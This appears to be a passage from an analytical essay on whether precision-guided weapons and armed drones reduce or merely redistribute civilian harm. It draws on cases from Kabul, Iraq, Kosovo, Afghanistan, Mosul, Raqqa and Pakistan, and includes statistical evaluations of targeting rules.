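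Crews can also identify a target correctly but fail to see the people near it. Aerial video doesn't show people under roofs or trees. Khan (2021), in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, found cases where analysts reported no civilians because families were sleeping through the day during Ramadan or had gathered in one house for protection. The Air Force analysts in Afghanistan found that strikes on buildings generally killed the most civilians per strike.

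Secondary explosions at a target can add to the harm and mislead the people watching. In November 2016, a US task force near Raqqa, in Syria, was looking for an explosives factory and struck a truck leaving a walled compound. The team thought the blast had set off secondary explosions, took these as proof that the truck was carrying explosives, and got approval to bomb three buildings in the compound. A later review found no secondary explosions. According to *"Mistakes" in War*, the blast had looked larger only because the truck was close to a building, and the compound was probably a cotton gin.

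Old information can have the same result. On 28 February 2026, a US Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. At least 175 people died, most of them children, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). A preliminary military investigation, reported by The New York Times (2026), found that outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake. In July, three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck the old data, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

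### The Kabul strike

Several of these problems occurred together in a US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan. The drone fired a single Hellfire missile at a white Toyota Corolla and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, an attack at the airport had killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians.

U.S. Central Command (2021) explained how the team had chosen the car. In the 36 hours before the strike, the team received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about possible attacks, and several mentioned a white Corolla. On the morning of the strike, one stopped at a compound that the team linked to ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State. The team had started the day with as many as six drones over the compound, and it followed the car for about eight hours. It saw men load the boot with items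 it took for explosives. When the car parked in another compound, about three kilometres from the airport, the team decided to fire while the car was stationary, to lower the risk to civilians. It also set the missile to explode inside the car.

The missile hit the car, but the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *'Confirmation Bias' Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* reports that the Air Force's inspector general blamed the error on confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. For example, the team had seen someone hand over a computer bag, the kind of bag the airport attacker had used. The drone operators could add context only through a secure chat system.

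Video from two minutes before the launch shows a child in the compound. The inspector general told CBS News that nobody noticed the child at the time, and the team reported only two adult men. The fireball was much larger than a Hellfire should produce, and officials initially said the strike had destroyed a car full of explosives. Central Command later concluded that a propane tank behind the car had most likely caught fire.

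A large bomb would probably have killed more people in the same compound, so the missile's accuracy and small warhead may well have reduced the harm from the mistake. But if the team had only had a large bomb, it might not have attacked at all.

The inspector general warned against drawing wider conclusions from what he called a "very unique" strike, made under great time pressure. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argued that his account still raised serious questions about the drone programme's methods. Khan's findings from the Iraq and Syria records support that view, since strikes planned well in advance frequently killed civilians too.

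### Deaths missing from the official count

JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report on failed Afghanistan drone* (2023) reports that the military learned of civilian casualties in Kabul by 2 a.m. the next day but didn't officially acknowledge the deaths until mid-September. Central Command had said within about six hours that civilian casualties were possible. In Iraq and Syria, many deaths never entered the official count.

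Khan and Gopal tested that count on the ground. They visited the site of every air strike they could identify in three areas of northern Iraq that ISIS had held, 103 sites in all. They interviewed witnesses, searched the rubble for bomb fragments and signs of fighters, and compared satellite images from before and after. Coalition analysts then checked the sites against their strike log. Thirty were within 50 metres of a recorded strike, and six of those 30 strikes had killed civilians, at least 21 in total. When the limit was 600 metres, 15 of 65 strikes had killed civilians, at least 54 in total. Either way, roughly one strike in five had killed a civilian. By the coalition's own count, 89 of more than 14,000 strikes had killed civilians, or one in 157.

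The ratio between the two rates, 31 to 1, probably overstates the undercounting. All three areas were towns or city neighbourhoods, while the official rate covers the whole air war in Iraq, including strikes in less populated places. The sample is also small, with six deadly strikes out of 30, and the true rate in built-up areas could be as low as 10%. But the gap is far too large for these two factors to explain all of it. In the centre of Qaiyara, one of the towns, Khan and Gopal found that 13 of 40 air strikes had killed 43 civilians. The coalition had acknowledged one death in or near the town, and the Iraqi air force, which also bombed the area, had acknowledged none.

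The military often judged reports of civilian deaths using the same kinds of evidence that had led to the strikes. Khan obtained 1,311 of its assessments and found that the military had accepted 216 reports as credible and that officials had interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases. Officials regularly dismissed reports because the video showed no bodies in the rubble, although the footage was often too short to tell. They rejected others because the strike log showed no strike nearby, but the log was incomplete. The nearest strike it listed was 600 metres from Qaiyara's water plant, yet the coalition had posted a video of a direct hit on the plant.

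This also distorts the official picture of why civilians die, because a camera that misses a family under a roof before a strike will often miss the bodies afterwards. Failure to detect civilians was a factor in about a fifth of the cases the military accepted as credible. At the sites that Times reporters visited, the share was 37%, and those cases accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths and injuries, according to *"Mistakes" in War*.

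The official rate in Iraq, about 0.6%, is close to the rates that Meilinger and the Air Force analysts found for Afghanistan. The Afghan rates relied on incidents that Human Rights Watch could document, so they may also be much too low, especially for strikes on buildings. A commander who trusts such averages will think a strike in a town is safer than it is and may take more risk, like the overconfident developer in Trammell's model.

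## Guided weapons and strikes in populated areas

Commanders approve strikes one target at a time, using a forecast of how many civilians each strike will kill. More accurate weapons lower the forecast, so a target they once refused can become acceptable, as the city did in the invented example.

### How a lower forecast opens a target

Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits excessive civilian harm but sets no numerical limit. Human Rights Watch's *The Nato Air Campaign* notes that the International Committee of the Red Cross, the main authority on these rules, thinks no military advantage can justify very high civilian casualties. Below that level, what counts as excessive depends heavily on how much the attacker values the target. Conetta quotes a military lawyer who had approved strikes that could have caused some 3,000 civilian casualties and had questioned others that put fewer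 than 20 lives at risk. A target's value also depends on the war plan. If the plan is to topple a government by killing its leaders, a house where one of them might be sleeping becomes a very valuable target.

Armed forces add their own rules of engagement, which Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* describes as stricter than the law. One such rule requires someone more senior to approve a strike if the forecast collateral damage is above a set level. Human Rights Watch's *Conduct of the Air War* explains that US planners make this forecast with a computer model, and that they made the forecasts for the planned targets of the 2003 Iraq war many months in advance.

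Suppose a commander may approve any strike with a forecast of up to L deaths, and better guidance cuts every forecast by a fraction r. The commander can now also approve strikes on targets whose old forecasts were above L but no higher than L/(1 − r). Their new forecasts lie between (1 − r)L and L. If L is 30 and guidance halves the forecasts, targets with old forecasts of 30 to 60 deaths become available, and each new strike will probably kill between 15 and 30 people. Unless the improvement is very large, the new strikes are among the deadliest that the rule allows. A single new strike that kills 20 people offsets the 20 deaths avoided when the forecasts for 20 ordinary strikes fall from two deaths to one.

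This only happens if there are targets in that range that the commander wants to hit. In open desert there may be none.

### The cut-off of 30 in Iraq

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, planners needed approval from President Bush or Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, for strikes expected to kill 30 or more people, according to Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon intelligence analyst, in Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing*. Garlasco gave the example of a strike on Saddam Hussein, in which killing up to 29 people was "not a problem".

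*U.S. Attacked Iraqi Defenses Starting in 2002* (Gordon, 2003), published in The New York Times, reported on an assessment of the allied air war that its commander, Lieutenant General Michael Moseley, presented that July. According to Dawn's *US used UN resolutions cover to attack Iraq*, planners proposed more than 50 strikes that they thought likely to kill more than 30 civilians each, and all were approved. These made up about 0.25% of the roughly 20,000 strikes in the war. If aircraft had carried out all 50 and the forecasts had been right, those strikes would have killed more than 1,500 people.

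Fifty approvals and no refusals could mean that the review was a formality, or that planners only proposed strikes they expected to pass. A senior official at US Central Command gave Human Rights Watch a somewhat different account. He said that officers had presented Bush with a list of 24 to 28 targets with high forecasts, and that aircraft hit 20 of them. Planners had begun with more than 11,000 aim points, discarded many and "mitigated" many others. The two accounts may count different things, since one target can take several strikes. But in both, 30 was the threshold for sending the decision to Washington, and aircraft could still strike targets above it.

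Of the cases in these accounts, the mitigated targets come closest to showing how making each use safer can lead to wider use. Planners change the weapon, the angle or the time of the strike until the forecast of civilian deaths is acceptable, and then strike. People living nearby are safer than they would be in a careless attack on the same target, but less safe than if the planners had decided not to strike it. A planner who lowers the forecast from 35 deaths to 25 also removes the strike from Rumsfeld's review.

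The US strikes on Iraqi leaders took place in more dangerous settings than those in Afghanistan. In Afghanistan, US aircraft had mostly attacked leaders in relatively remote areas, but in Iraq they bombed densely populated neighbourhoods. Human Rights Watch counted 50 failed strikes on Iraqi leaders and found that four of them alone had killed 42 civilians. The United States had located some of the leaders by tracking their satellite phones, which gave a position only to within 100 metres. A bomb that usually lands within 8 metres of its aim point could therefore still land about 100 metres from the leader. Central Command also failed to make adequate collateral damage estimates for some of these strikes because it thought there was no time.

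Accuracy probably did encourage these attacks. It is hard to imagine an air force with only unguided bombs making 50 attempts to kill one man in a house in Baghdad. In Afghanistan, the US military had introduced its process for striking fleeting targets when it combined very accurate weapons with the ability to pick targets in near-real time. In August 2003, an Air Force report recommended studying how far the technology was driving the doctrine.

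The planned strikes went much better. After a month of investigation in Iraq, Human Rights Watch concluded that the bombing had done little harm to civilians in most cases, and that the coalition had largely avoided some practices of earlier wars, such as heavy use of cluster bombs near homes. Guidance and careful planning seem to have made most of the air campaign safer, but the strikes on leaders offset some of that gain.

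It is unclear how much of the safety gained from guided weapons was offset by riskier use. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Pentagon officials predicted that the war could kill fewer civilians than the 1991 Gulf War, in which an estimated 3,500 had died, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Civilian Killings Would Be Minimal, Defense Officials Say*. They were counting on guided bombs to limit deaths despite an intense bombing campaign and possible fighting in Baghdad. But US forces killed at least 5,529 civilians in 2003, almost all during the invasion, according to Iraq Body Count figures used by Airwars, a London-based group that monitors civilian harm. Not all of these deaths were from bombing, since ground-launched cluster munitions were a major cause. The war's aim was also much more ambitious than in 1991, because overthrowing the government meant taking its cities. If confidence in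 guided bombs made leaders more willing to start such a war, that effect was larger than any effect on individual strikes. The forecast doesn't show that it did, only that officials expected few civilian deaths.

The leadership strikes support Conetta's claim that air forces "spend down" their improved safety. He also lists mistaken strikes on hospitals, mosques and wedding parties, and suggests that crews might not have attempted any of them without undue confidence in precision. That list is weaker evidence, because air forces bombed cities long before they had guided weapons, often far more heavily. To show that improved safety led an air force to take on riskier strikes, one needs examples of targets that it refused when forecast civilian harm was high and struck once the forecast fell. Conetta's list doesn't record which targets planners had previously refused.

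### Kosovo and Afghanistan

Two wars two years apart seem to offer a better test. In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to drive its forces out of Kosovo. In October 2001, the United States began bombing Afghanistan. It used fewer bombs than NATO had, and the share that were guided was about twice as high. If guidance made each bomb safer and nothing else changed, the number of civilians killed per bomb should have fallen.

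Conetta (2002), in *Operation Enduring Freedom*, estimated that the bombing of Afghanistan had killed 1,000 to 1,300 civilians by the start of 2002. He argued that the rate of civilian deaths per bomb had risen since the 1999 Kosovo campaign. Pearce (2002), in *AFGHANISTAN*, quotes his finding that the rate was "perhaps four times higher" than in 1999, and gives a total of at least 12,000 bombs and missiles up to 10 December 2001. For Kosovo, Human Rights Watch confirmed 90 incidents in which between 489 and 528 civilians died, and The Dupuy Institute's *Bombing Kosovo in 1999 versus the Islamic State in 2015* gives a total of 23,614 munitions.

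| | Kosovo, 1999 | Afghanistan, late 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | 489–528 | 1,000–1,300 |
| Bombs and missiles | 23,614 | at least 12,000 |
| Guided share | 29–35% | about 60% |
| Deaths per 1,000 bombs and missiles | 21–22 | 83–108 |

The Afghan rate is therefore about four or five times as high. This rate is probably a slight overestimate, because the count of deaths continues to the end of December but the count of bombs stops three weeks earlier. MERIP gives a later total of 18,000 bombs, missiles and other ordnance, which would lower the rate to between 56 and 72.

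The death toll is the less reliable number. For Kosovo, Human Rights Watch researchers visited 91 cities, towns and villages after the war and inspected well over 250 sites, while Conetta worked from news reports. The American Journalism Review objected that counts like his didn't separate careful reconstructions from rumours that had passed through several news services. The Associated Press put the Afghan toll at only 500 to 600, according to an article archived by the Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq. The article's author, who had published a much higher count, thought Conetta's total was too low because it relied only on Western sources. Using the AP's death toll and MERIP's bomb count, the rate is 28 to 33 deaths per thousand bombs, only slightly above Kosovo's.

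A bomb is also a poor unit of use here, because if more of the bombs in Afghanistan hit their targets, the average bomb would do more damage to the enemy and to anyone nearby. *Military Operations* (2004), a report by the congressional auditor GAO, found that the share of attacks that damaged or destroyed their targets rose markedly from Kosovo to Afghanistan. StrategyPage's *Afghanistan* (2002) put the share of targets hit at about 40% in Kosovo and 75% in Afghanistan, without giving a source. If those figures are right and each bomb was one attempt on one target, NATO made about 9,400 hits in Kosovo and the United States about 9,000 in Afghanistan. That gives about 54 deaths per thousand hits in Kosovo and 111 to 144 in Afghanistan. The higher hit rate may therefore explain about half of the difference in deaths per bomb, but not the rest.

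Conetta attributed the higher rate to the mix of weapons, unreliable intelligence and the decision to bomb al-Qaeda and Taliban leaders in their houses. The United States had relied more on satellite-guided bombs, partly because aircraft could release them in large batches. It had also used many cluster bombs. If half the satellite-guided bombs land within 10 metres of the aim point, compared with 8 metres for laser-guided bombs, the circle containing that half has an area more than 50% larger.

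The difference in accuracy can't explain much, because the blast of a 2,000-pound bomb is so large that two metres either way rarely matter to the people next door. NATO also used cluster bombs, which caused at least seven of the 90 deadly incidents in Yugoslavia. Bad intelligence and attacks on houses are more convincing explanations. The attacks on houses look like risk compensation, because the attackers accepted targets with little room for error.

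But the attackers may have accepted strikes in populated areas for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In 1999, NATO had to keep 19 governments together, and allied governments reviewed targets in central Belgrade and others where civilian casualties were highly likely. According to Conetta, France resisted bombing the Yugoslav Socialist Party's building, where planners expected as many as 250 civilian casualties in nearby flats. He observes that the attacks of 11 September 2001 dramatically changed the politics of American intervention. The United States was probably less restrained by fear of a public outcry in Afghanistan, and might have bombed leaders' houses there even if its weapons had been no better than in 1999.

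The United States dropped fewer bombs and hit about as many targets, so the comparison doesn't show that greater accuracy led to more bombing. It may show a shift towards more dangerous targets, though the cause is uncertain.

Differences in where weapons were used also distort comparisons within the Kosovo war. Human Rights Watch could identify the weapon in only 28 of the 90 deadly incidents, and 21 of those involved guided weapons. Guided weapons made up about 35% of all the weapons used, so they seem to have caused far more than their share of deadly incidents. But NATO used them against bridges and targets in and around Belgrade, where many people were nearby, so location may explain the difference.

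Most of the 32 deadly incidents in Kosovo itself followed attacks on moving targets or on forces in the field, and only seven happened in densely populated urban areas. NATO aircraft killed 73 people while repeatedly bombing refugees along 12 miles of road, and as many as 87 displaced people died in woods near the village of Korisa. For many weeks NATO's aircraft had stayed above 15,000 feet to protect their crews. Human Rights Watch found too little evidence to determine whether this had kept pilots from recognising refugees.

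GAO lists the ability to bomb from higher, safer altitudes among the benefits of guided weapons. An air force can therefore use better accuracy to protect its crews, even if it chooses the same targets. A guided bomb dropped from high altitude may be as accurate as an unguided one dropped from low altitude, but the pilot sees less of what is on the ground.

### Mosul and Raqqa

Guided bombs were normal by the time a US-led coalition fought the Islamic State for its two largest cities, Mosul and Raqqa. Iraqi forces took Mosul between October 2016 and July 2017. In Raqqa, from June to October 2017, the Syrian Democratic Forces, a Kurdish-led militia alliance, did the ground fighting with coalition air and artillery support. Coalition aircraft dropped more than 118,000 munitions over the whole campaign up to 2019, according to Air University's *Response to the New York Times Civilian Casualty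 Files*.

Estimates of civilian deaths vary widely. For Mosul, Fox reports a US military range of 320 to 1,400 and figures of 10,000 to 11,000 from several non-governmental organisations. He concedes that public information can't show how many each side killed. For Raqqa, the coalition accepted responsibility for 178 deaths, according to *Civilian Casualties* by Raqqa is Being Slaughtered Silently. PAX and Airwars' *Through the Rubble* (2020) reports that coalition actions probably killed 1,600 or more. Amnesty International and Airwars had collected 1,000 names and verified 641 deaths on the ground, according to *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as ‘Cautionary Tale’* (2022). The coalition's figure of 178 is therefore certainly too low, though the figure of 1,600 is an estimate.

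The Pentagon commissioned a study of the battle from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which published *Understanding Civilian Harm in Raqqa and Its Implications for Future Conflicts* in 2022. RAND found that the Pentagon had followed its own policies, which went beyond what the law required, and that the main causes of civilian casualties were conditions on the ground and poor intelligence, according to Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022). RAND did not accuse the coalition of breaking the law of war.

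RAND was more critical of decisions made above the level of individual strikes. In May 2017, Jim Mattis, then defence secretary, announced that US forces would move from attrition to "annihilation" and stop Islamic State fighters escaping from Raqqa. He said the rules of engagement would stay the same. But Al-Monitor's *Pentagon could have done more to prevent casualties in key Syria battle* (2022) reports that encircling the city also made it harder for civilians to leave. The alternative was to push the fighters into less populated country, at the risk that some would get away.

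The United States also sent very few of its own troops, which accurate air power helped make possible. Fox quotes RAND's conclusion that this "effectively shifted risk from US military personnel to the civilian population of Raqqa". As with altitude in Kosovo, at least part of the benefit of better weapons went to the attackers' safety.

RAND also found that the military took care over individual strikes but not over their cumulative effect, according to *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as ‘Cautionary Tale’*. As in the invented example, planners can keep every strike below the cut-off and still do great harm in total. One coalition strike in Raqqa destroyed a five-storey building and killed at least 32 people sheltering in its basement, 20 of them children. A week later, another strike killed 27 people in a nearby building, many of them relatives of the first victims.

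### Fox's precision paradox

Fox blames much of the destruction of the two cities on what he calls the precision paradox, a cycle in which accurate strikes fail and lead to more strikes.

In Mosul, Islamic State fighters tunnelled from building to building. When a bomb hit the right building but missed the men, they moved to a nearby building, and the coalition found and struck them again. A US Army study group concluded that destroying buildings did not necessarily do comparable damage to the people in them, and that shrapnel and direct fire drove fighters out where blast did not. Fox also describes "morale strikes", in which aircraft bombed unimportant objects to encourage hesitant Iraqi troops to advance. If his account is right, these strikes are a clear example of unnecessary extra use, though he doesn't know how many civilians they killed.

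The argument is incomplete because unguided bombs also fail, and more often. Suppose each guided strike kills two civilians and has a one-in-four chance of driving the fighters out. Driving them out will take four strikes on average and kill eight civilians. If each unguided raid kills five civilians and has a one-in-ten chance of success, it will take ten raids on average and kill 50. Having to repeat guided strikes raises the death toll above what a planner would expect from one strike, but not above that of unguided raids.

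Accuracy can raise the death toll only if commanders begin attacks that they would have refused had they known how many strikes the job would take. That is plausible, because a commander might refuse an attack expected to kill eight people but approve four strikes one at a time, each expected to kill two. This is the same kind of mistake as overrating a safety improvement in Trammell's model, except that the commander overestimates the weapon's effectiveness rather than its safety.

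Airwars (2018) found that allegations of civilian deaths in Mosul closely tracked the number of munitions the coalition fired. This is consistent with more strikes causing more deaths. But heavy fighting would increase both, so the correlation doesn't show that failed strikes led to later ones.

Fox calls his paradox a heuristic rather than a law, because nobody can test it quantitatively, and most data on guided strikes are secret or don't exist. Some of his evidence counts against the stronger claim that guided and unguided campaigns cause comparable destruction. He cites analysts who found that one tonne of guided weapons replaced 12 to 20 tonnes of unguided ones in the 1991 Gulf War, and he accepts that guided weapons do more to spare civilians in counterterrorism than in conventional battles.

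### What the alternative would have been

Defenders of the coalition reply that the Islamic State chose the battlefield. It ruled Mosul and Raqqa, used residents as human shields and forced people to move to places where it expected fighting. The coalition went into the cities because the enemy was there, whereas the air force in the invented example started bombing the city because better guidance had made it possible.

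That is mostly right, but guided weapons may have helped push the enemy into cities. An armed group that aircraft can easily find and hit in open country has a strong reason to hide among civilians. Fox quotes Schmitt's warning that a side without precision weapons may turn to tactics that violate the most basic principles of the law of war. The Islamic State would have wanted to hold cities anyway, for their people and money, so guided weapons are at most part of the explanation.

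Another reply is that without guided weapons, somebody would have bombed the cities with unguided ones, as Russian forces did in Grozny, the Chechen capital, and the Syrian government and Russia did in Aleppo. Air University's response to Khan's reporting describes a huge moral, legal and operational difference between the coalition's methods and the bombing of Aleppo, where the attackers did not make comparable estimates of collateral damage or keep similar no-strike lists.

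Airwars' *Death in the City* (2018) compared the coalition's battles in Mosul and Raqqa with the Syrian government and Russia's attacks on Aleppo and Eastern Ghouta. It found the same two main causes of civilian harm in both campaigns, the intensity of the assault and the density of the population, even though the coalition used guided weapons. But the comparison can't isolate what guidance contributed, because Aleppo and Eastern Ghouta had escape corridors for civilians and Mosul and Raqqa did not. The corridors may have saved lives that unguided weapons and deliberate attacks on civilians would otherwise have taken. The comparison does suggest that letting people leave can matter as much as the choice of bomb.

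Longer comparisons depend even more on the baseline. Meilinger compares recent American wars with Vietnam and finds that civilian casualties have fallen dramatically. By Conetta's count, US operations killed about 50,000 people, including soldiers, between the first Gulf War and early 2004, compared with about 2,000 in the 14 years before that war. Both comparisons mix changes in weapons with changes in the wars. Conetta saw no real paradox in his figures. He argued in 2004 that a country's war aims, plans and readiness to use force can produce almost any number of deaths over a decade, and that it is still better to have accurate weapons than not.

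With only unguided bombs in 2017, the coalition could still have bombed Raqqa, sent in many more of its own soldiers, or left the city to the Islamic State for longer. Unguided bombing, as in Aleppo, would probably have killed more civilians than the guided strikes did. A larger ground force might have killed fewer, because troops can sometimes see who is in a building before they attack it, but more of the soldiers would have died. RAND's criticism suggests that a larger ground force was at least a real option. If so, the coalition responded to better weapons by using more of them in place of soldiers, in a city where it would have been fighting anyway.

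## Armed drones and the effect of stricter rules

Air power replaced some of the soldiers in Raqqa, but an armed drone can replace all of them. Its crew flies it over a satellite link, often from another continent, so nobody on the attacking side dies if it crashes. It can also circle above a house for hours or days, while a jet passes over in seconds. Drones can therefore lower the risk to the attacker's people and, at least in principle, to civilians near the target. Either change could lead a government to use force where it used to hold back.

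### The moral hazard argument

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when somebody else bears the consequences. Critics of drones argue that governments often avoid or abandon operations because their own soldiers might die, and that drones remove this restraint. In *The Wrong Option* (Cato Unbound, 2012), David Cortright gave the examples of the United States calling off operations after the 1983 bombing of the Marine barracks in Beirut and after the "Black Hawk down" battle in Somalia a decade later. Both operations had already begun, so the examples show that casualties can end an intervention, but not that a lack of casualties leads to new ones.

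A group of former officials, officers and academics reached a similar conclusion in the Stimson Center's *Recommendations and Report of the Task Force on US Drone Policy* (2014). John Abizaid, a retired general who had led US Central Command, and the law professor Rosa Brooks chaired the group. Its members thought drones had enabled a policy of killing individuals across borders that the United States would probably not have adopted otherwise. They worried that the country would use drones to pursue targets that weren't worth risking a pilot or a special forces team.

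The task force found that drones aren't inherently cheaper than crewed aircraft, counting the staff, bases and analysts behind them. Their main advantages are that they save American lives and avoid political trouble, since some governments will accept missile strikes on their territory but not American troops. In 2014 drones were easy targets for modern air defences, so they were mainly useful where the local government consented or couldn't shoot them down.

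John Kaag and Sarah Kreps made a different argument in a 2012 essay quoted by Foreign Policy In Focus. They suggested that accuracy itself could make officials careless about whom they target, because a missile is exact while terms such as "terrorist" and "contingent threat" are vague. American practice at the time is some evidence for this. In what officials called signature strikes, drone crews attacked unidentified people for behaviour that looked suspicious. That behaviour could be as little as young men doing jumping jacks at an apparent training camp, according to *Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021).

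The two arguments have different consequences for civilians. If better cameras and smaller missiles make each strike safer for people nearby, total harm rises only if extra strikes outweigh that gain. Removing the pilot doesn't make a strike any safer for them, so any strike that a government carries out solely because no American is at risk can only add to civilian harm, unless it prevents some other violence.

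### Ten times as many strikes

The United States carried out 57 strikes outside its declared wars during George W. Bush's eight years in office and at least 563 during Barack Obama's eight, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom. Most were drone strikes. The table covers Obama's two terms.

| | Strikes | Reported civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 373 | 257–634 |
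| Yemen | 158–178 | 124–161 |
| Somalia | 32–39 | 3–12 |
| Total | 563–590 | 384–807 |

That is roughly 0.7 to 1.4 civilian deaths per strike. Some of the worst cases did not involve drones. Obama's first strike in Yemen used cluster munitions and killed 55 people, 21 of them children.

The US government's estimate for 2009 to 2015 was 64 to 116 civilian deaths, while the Bureau's was 380 to 801. CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military, said in 2014 that the official figures could be too low because casualties are hard to see from the air and because officials counted fewer of the dead as civilians than they would have under international law.

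The tenfold rise fits the moral hazard argument but has other possible causes. The United States first killed someone with an armed drone in 2002 and began its campaign in Pakistan in 2004, so Bush had the technology for only part of his presidency. Strikes had already become more frequent in the second half of 2008, before Obama took office. Strikes in Pakistan peaked at 128 in 2010, partly because Obama was sending more troops to Afghanistan and the strikes helped protect them from fighters based across the border.

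Strikes in Pakistan also fell again, to only three in 2016, although drones were as easy to use as before. New America's *Quietly, Pakistan Wages a Deadly Drone Campaign Inside Its Own Borders* (2025) gives 13 for Donald Trump's first year as president and none since mid-2018. Strikes increased elsewhere, and The Intercept (2017) reported that the overall monthly rate of drone strikes early in Trump's term was almost four times Obama's average. Drones made a large campaign possible, but how often presidents used them also depended on the war in neighboring Afghanistan, the host government and the number of available targets.

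The best evidence that ease of use mattered may be Obama's own statement, quoted by Raman and colleagues, that the "machinery of it started becoming too easy".

### What the drones replaced

Defenders of drones reply that strikes should be compared with the other available options. Daniel Byman argued for Brookings that critics often ignore how risky or unrealistic those alternatives were. Capturing militants would be better, since they can be questioned, but it means sending people to get them. Christine Fair, a political scientist who studies Pakistan, pointed out that the tribal areas had no police who could make an arrest. The realistic alternative was an offensive by the Pakistani army, whose operations were imprecise and had driven as many as four million people from their homes.

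Suppose a drone strike kills d civilians on average, and the raid or offensive it might replace kills a. Drones then reduce total civilian deaths only if the share of strikes that replace such an operation is greater than d/a. For example, if a strike kills one civilian and the alternative kills four, more than one in four strikes must replace a raid or offensive.

No one has measured what share of the drone strikes replaced other military operations. The United States had not been sending hundreds of raiding parties into Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia under Bush, so most of the extra strikes can't have replaced American raids that were already taking place. They might have replaced raids that a worried president would otherwise have ordered. If a few dozen strikes prevented one large Pakistani offensive, the harm avoided could outweigh the harm from many strikes that replaced nothing. But Pakistan's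 army carried out an 18-month offensive in the tribal areas anyway.

According to the Hoover Institution, Obama administration officials argued in 2011 that drones could replace conventional land forces, and this argument was later used to justify cutting the US Army and Marine Corps by more than 100,000 troops. Cuts that large also leave presidents with fewer alternatives to a drone strike.

It isn't clear whether drones were safer per strike than crewed aircraft. The Stimson Center's task force thought they were, because their crews could watch a target for a long time, and called the claim that drones caused excessive civilian casualties baseless in most respects. But CNA found that drone attacks in Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011 were ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties than attacks by crewed aircraft. It blamed failures in other parts of the targeting process, such as planning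 and training, rather than the drones themselves. Airwars compared official figures and found about one civilian death for every seven covert strikes, against one for every 11 international air strikes in Afghanistan in 2014.

These comparisons mix different kinds of mission. A jet called in to help soldiers in a firefight may bomb an empty hillside, while a drone used to hunt one man may follow him to his family's house. The figures still show that a weapon with better cameras is not necessarily safer in practice.

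Deaths are also only part of the harm. Aidan Milliff and three colleagues used the phone records of nearly half of Yemen's adults to study 74 drone strikes between 2010 and 2012. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Hidden Costs of Precision*, they report that about 5% of the people near a strike fled the area within 24 hours, and more than a fifth of those were still away after 30 days. Five attacks without drones, including two bombings and an explosion at a factory, displaced 1.7% on average. People fled even when a strike killed no civilians. The team favors the explanation that people fear an unseen weapon that may come back. More frequent strikes would presumably increase that fear.

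### The "near certainty" rule in Pakistan

On 23 May 2013, Obama announced that the United States would strike outside its declared wars only with near certainty that no civilians would be killed or injured. Under Bush, officials needed only "reasonable certainty", which left room for some civilian deaths. Obama's policy also required near certainty that the target was present and correctly identified. The target had to pose a continuing and imminent threat to Americans, and capture had to be infeasible. In practice, these rules put more weight on the collateral damage estimate, the lawyers' review and the intelligence officer's case for the target.

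The missiles and drones did not change suddenly when the rule took effect, so the policy can be used to test the effect of a rule by itself. Raman and colleagues did this with the Bureau's data on Pakistan. They took the midpoint of each range of reported civilian deaths, added up the deaths for each month, and fitted one trend line to the months before the rule and another to the months after it. They estimated the rule's effect as the size of the jump between the two lines at the cutoff. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, assumes that other influences on civilian deaths change gradually, so a sudden jump must come from the rule.

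They used July 2011 as the cutoff, almost two years before the speech. Former officials, including Luke Hartig, who helped write and run the policy at the White House, told them that the stricter standard took effect well before Obama announced it. A statistical search for the sharpest break in the death figures also pointed to a date between May and August 2011. Most of the fall had already happened by the time of the speech, so critics such as the lawyer Jameel Jaffer, who looked for an effect after it, found little.

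At the cutoff, civilian deaths dropped by about 12 a month and by about two per strike. The share of the dead who were reported as combatants rose by about 20 percentage points. The averages before and after show similar changes.

| | Before July 2011 | From July 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 263 | 167 |
| Civilian deaths | 607 | 90 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Strikes per month | 5.2 | 3.2 |
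| Civilian deaths per month | 11.9 | 1.7 |

Raman and colleagues also estimated that the rule averted 320 deaths. For each strike after the cutoff, they drew death tolls at random from Obama's earlier strikes, which had killed 2.8 civilians on average. They repeated this 5,000 times, compared the average draw with that strike's actual toll, and added up the differences.

Their figures also bear on the common objection that strict rules make the military miss its targets. Brookings' *Biden can reduce civilian casualties during US drone strikes. Here's how*, by the same researchers, quotes a policy analyst who warned of "missed opportunities" to hit terrorists. Missed opportunities are hard to count, but strikes that went ahead after July 2011 killed about 5.5 reported combatants each, compared with 6.3 before. The researchers added at the Modern War Institute that no attack on the United States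 had come from Pakistan as a result of the stricter rule. That is weak evidence, since such attacks were very rare under the old rule too.

### Did the rule cause the fall?

The statistical evidence for a sudden shift is suggestive but not firm. By the researchers' most cautious test, if nothing had changed in July 2011, a shift in monthly deaths as large as the one they found would appear about 7% of the time, and a shift in deaths per strike as large as theirs about 10% of the time. When they widened the comparison from 22 months on each side to 48, the drop in monthly deaths shrank to between eight and ten, and the 7% figure rose to 14%. They found no significant shift when they analysed individual strikes instead of months. They had also chosen the cutoff partly by looking for a break in the same death figures, so finding one there is less surprising, although the officials' accounts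 support the date.

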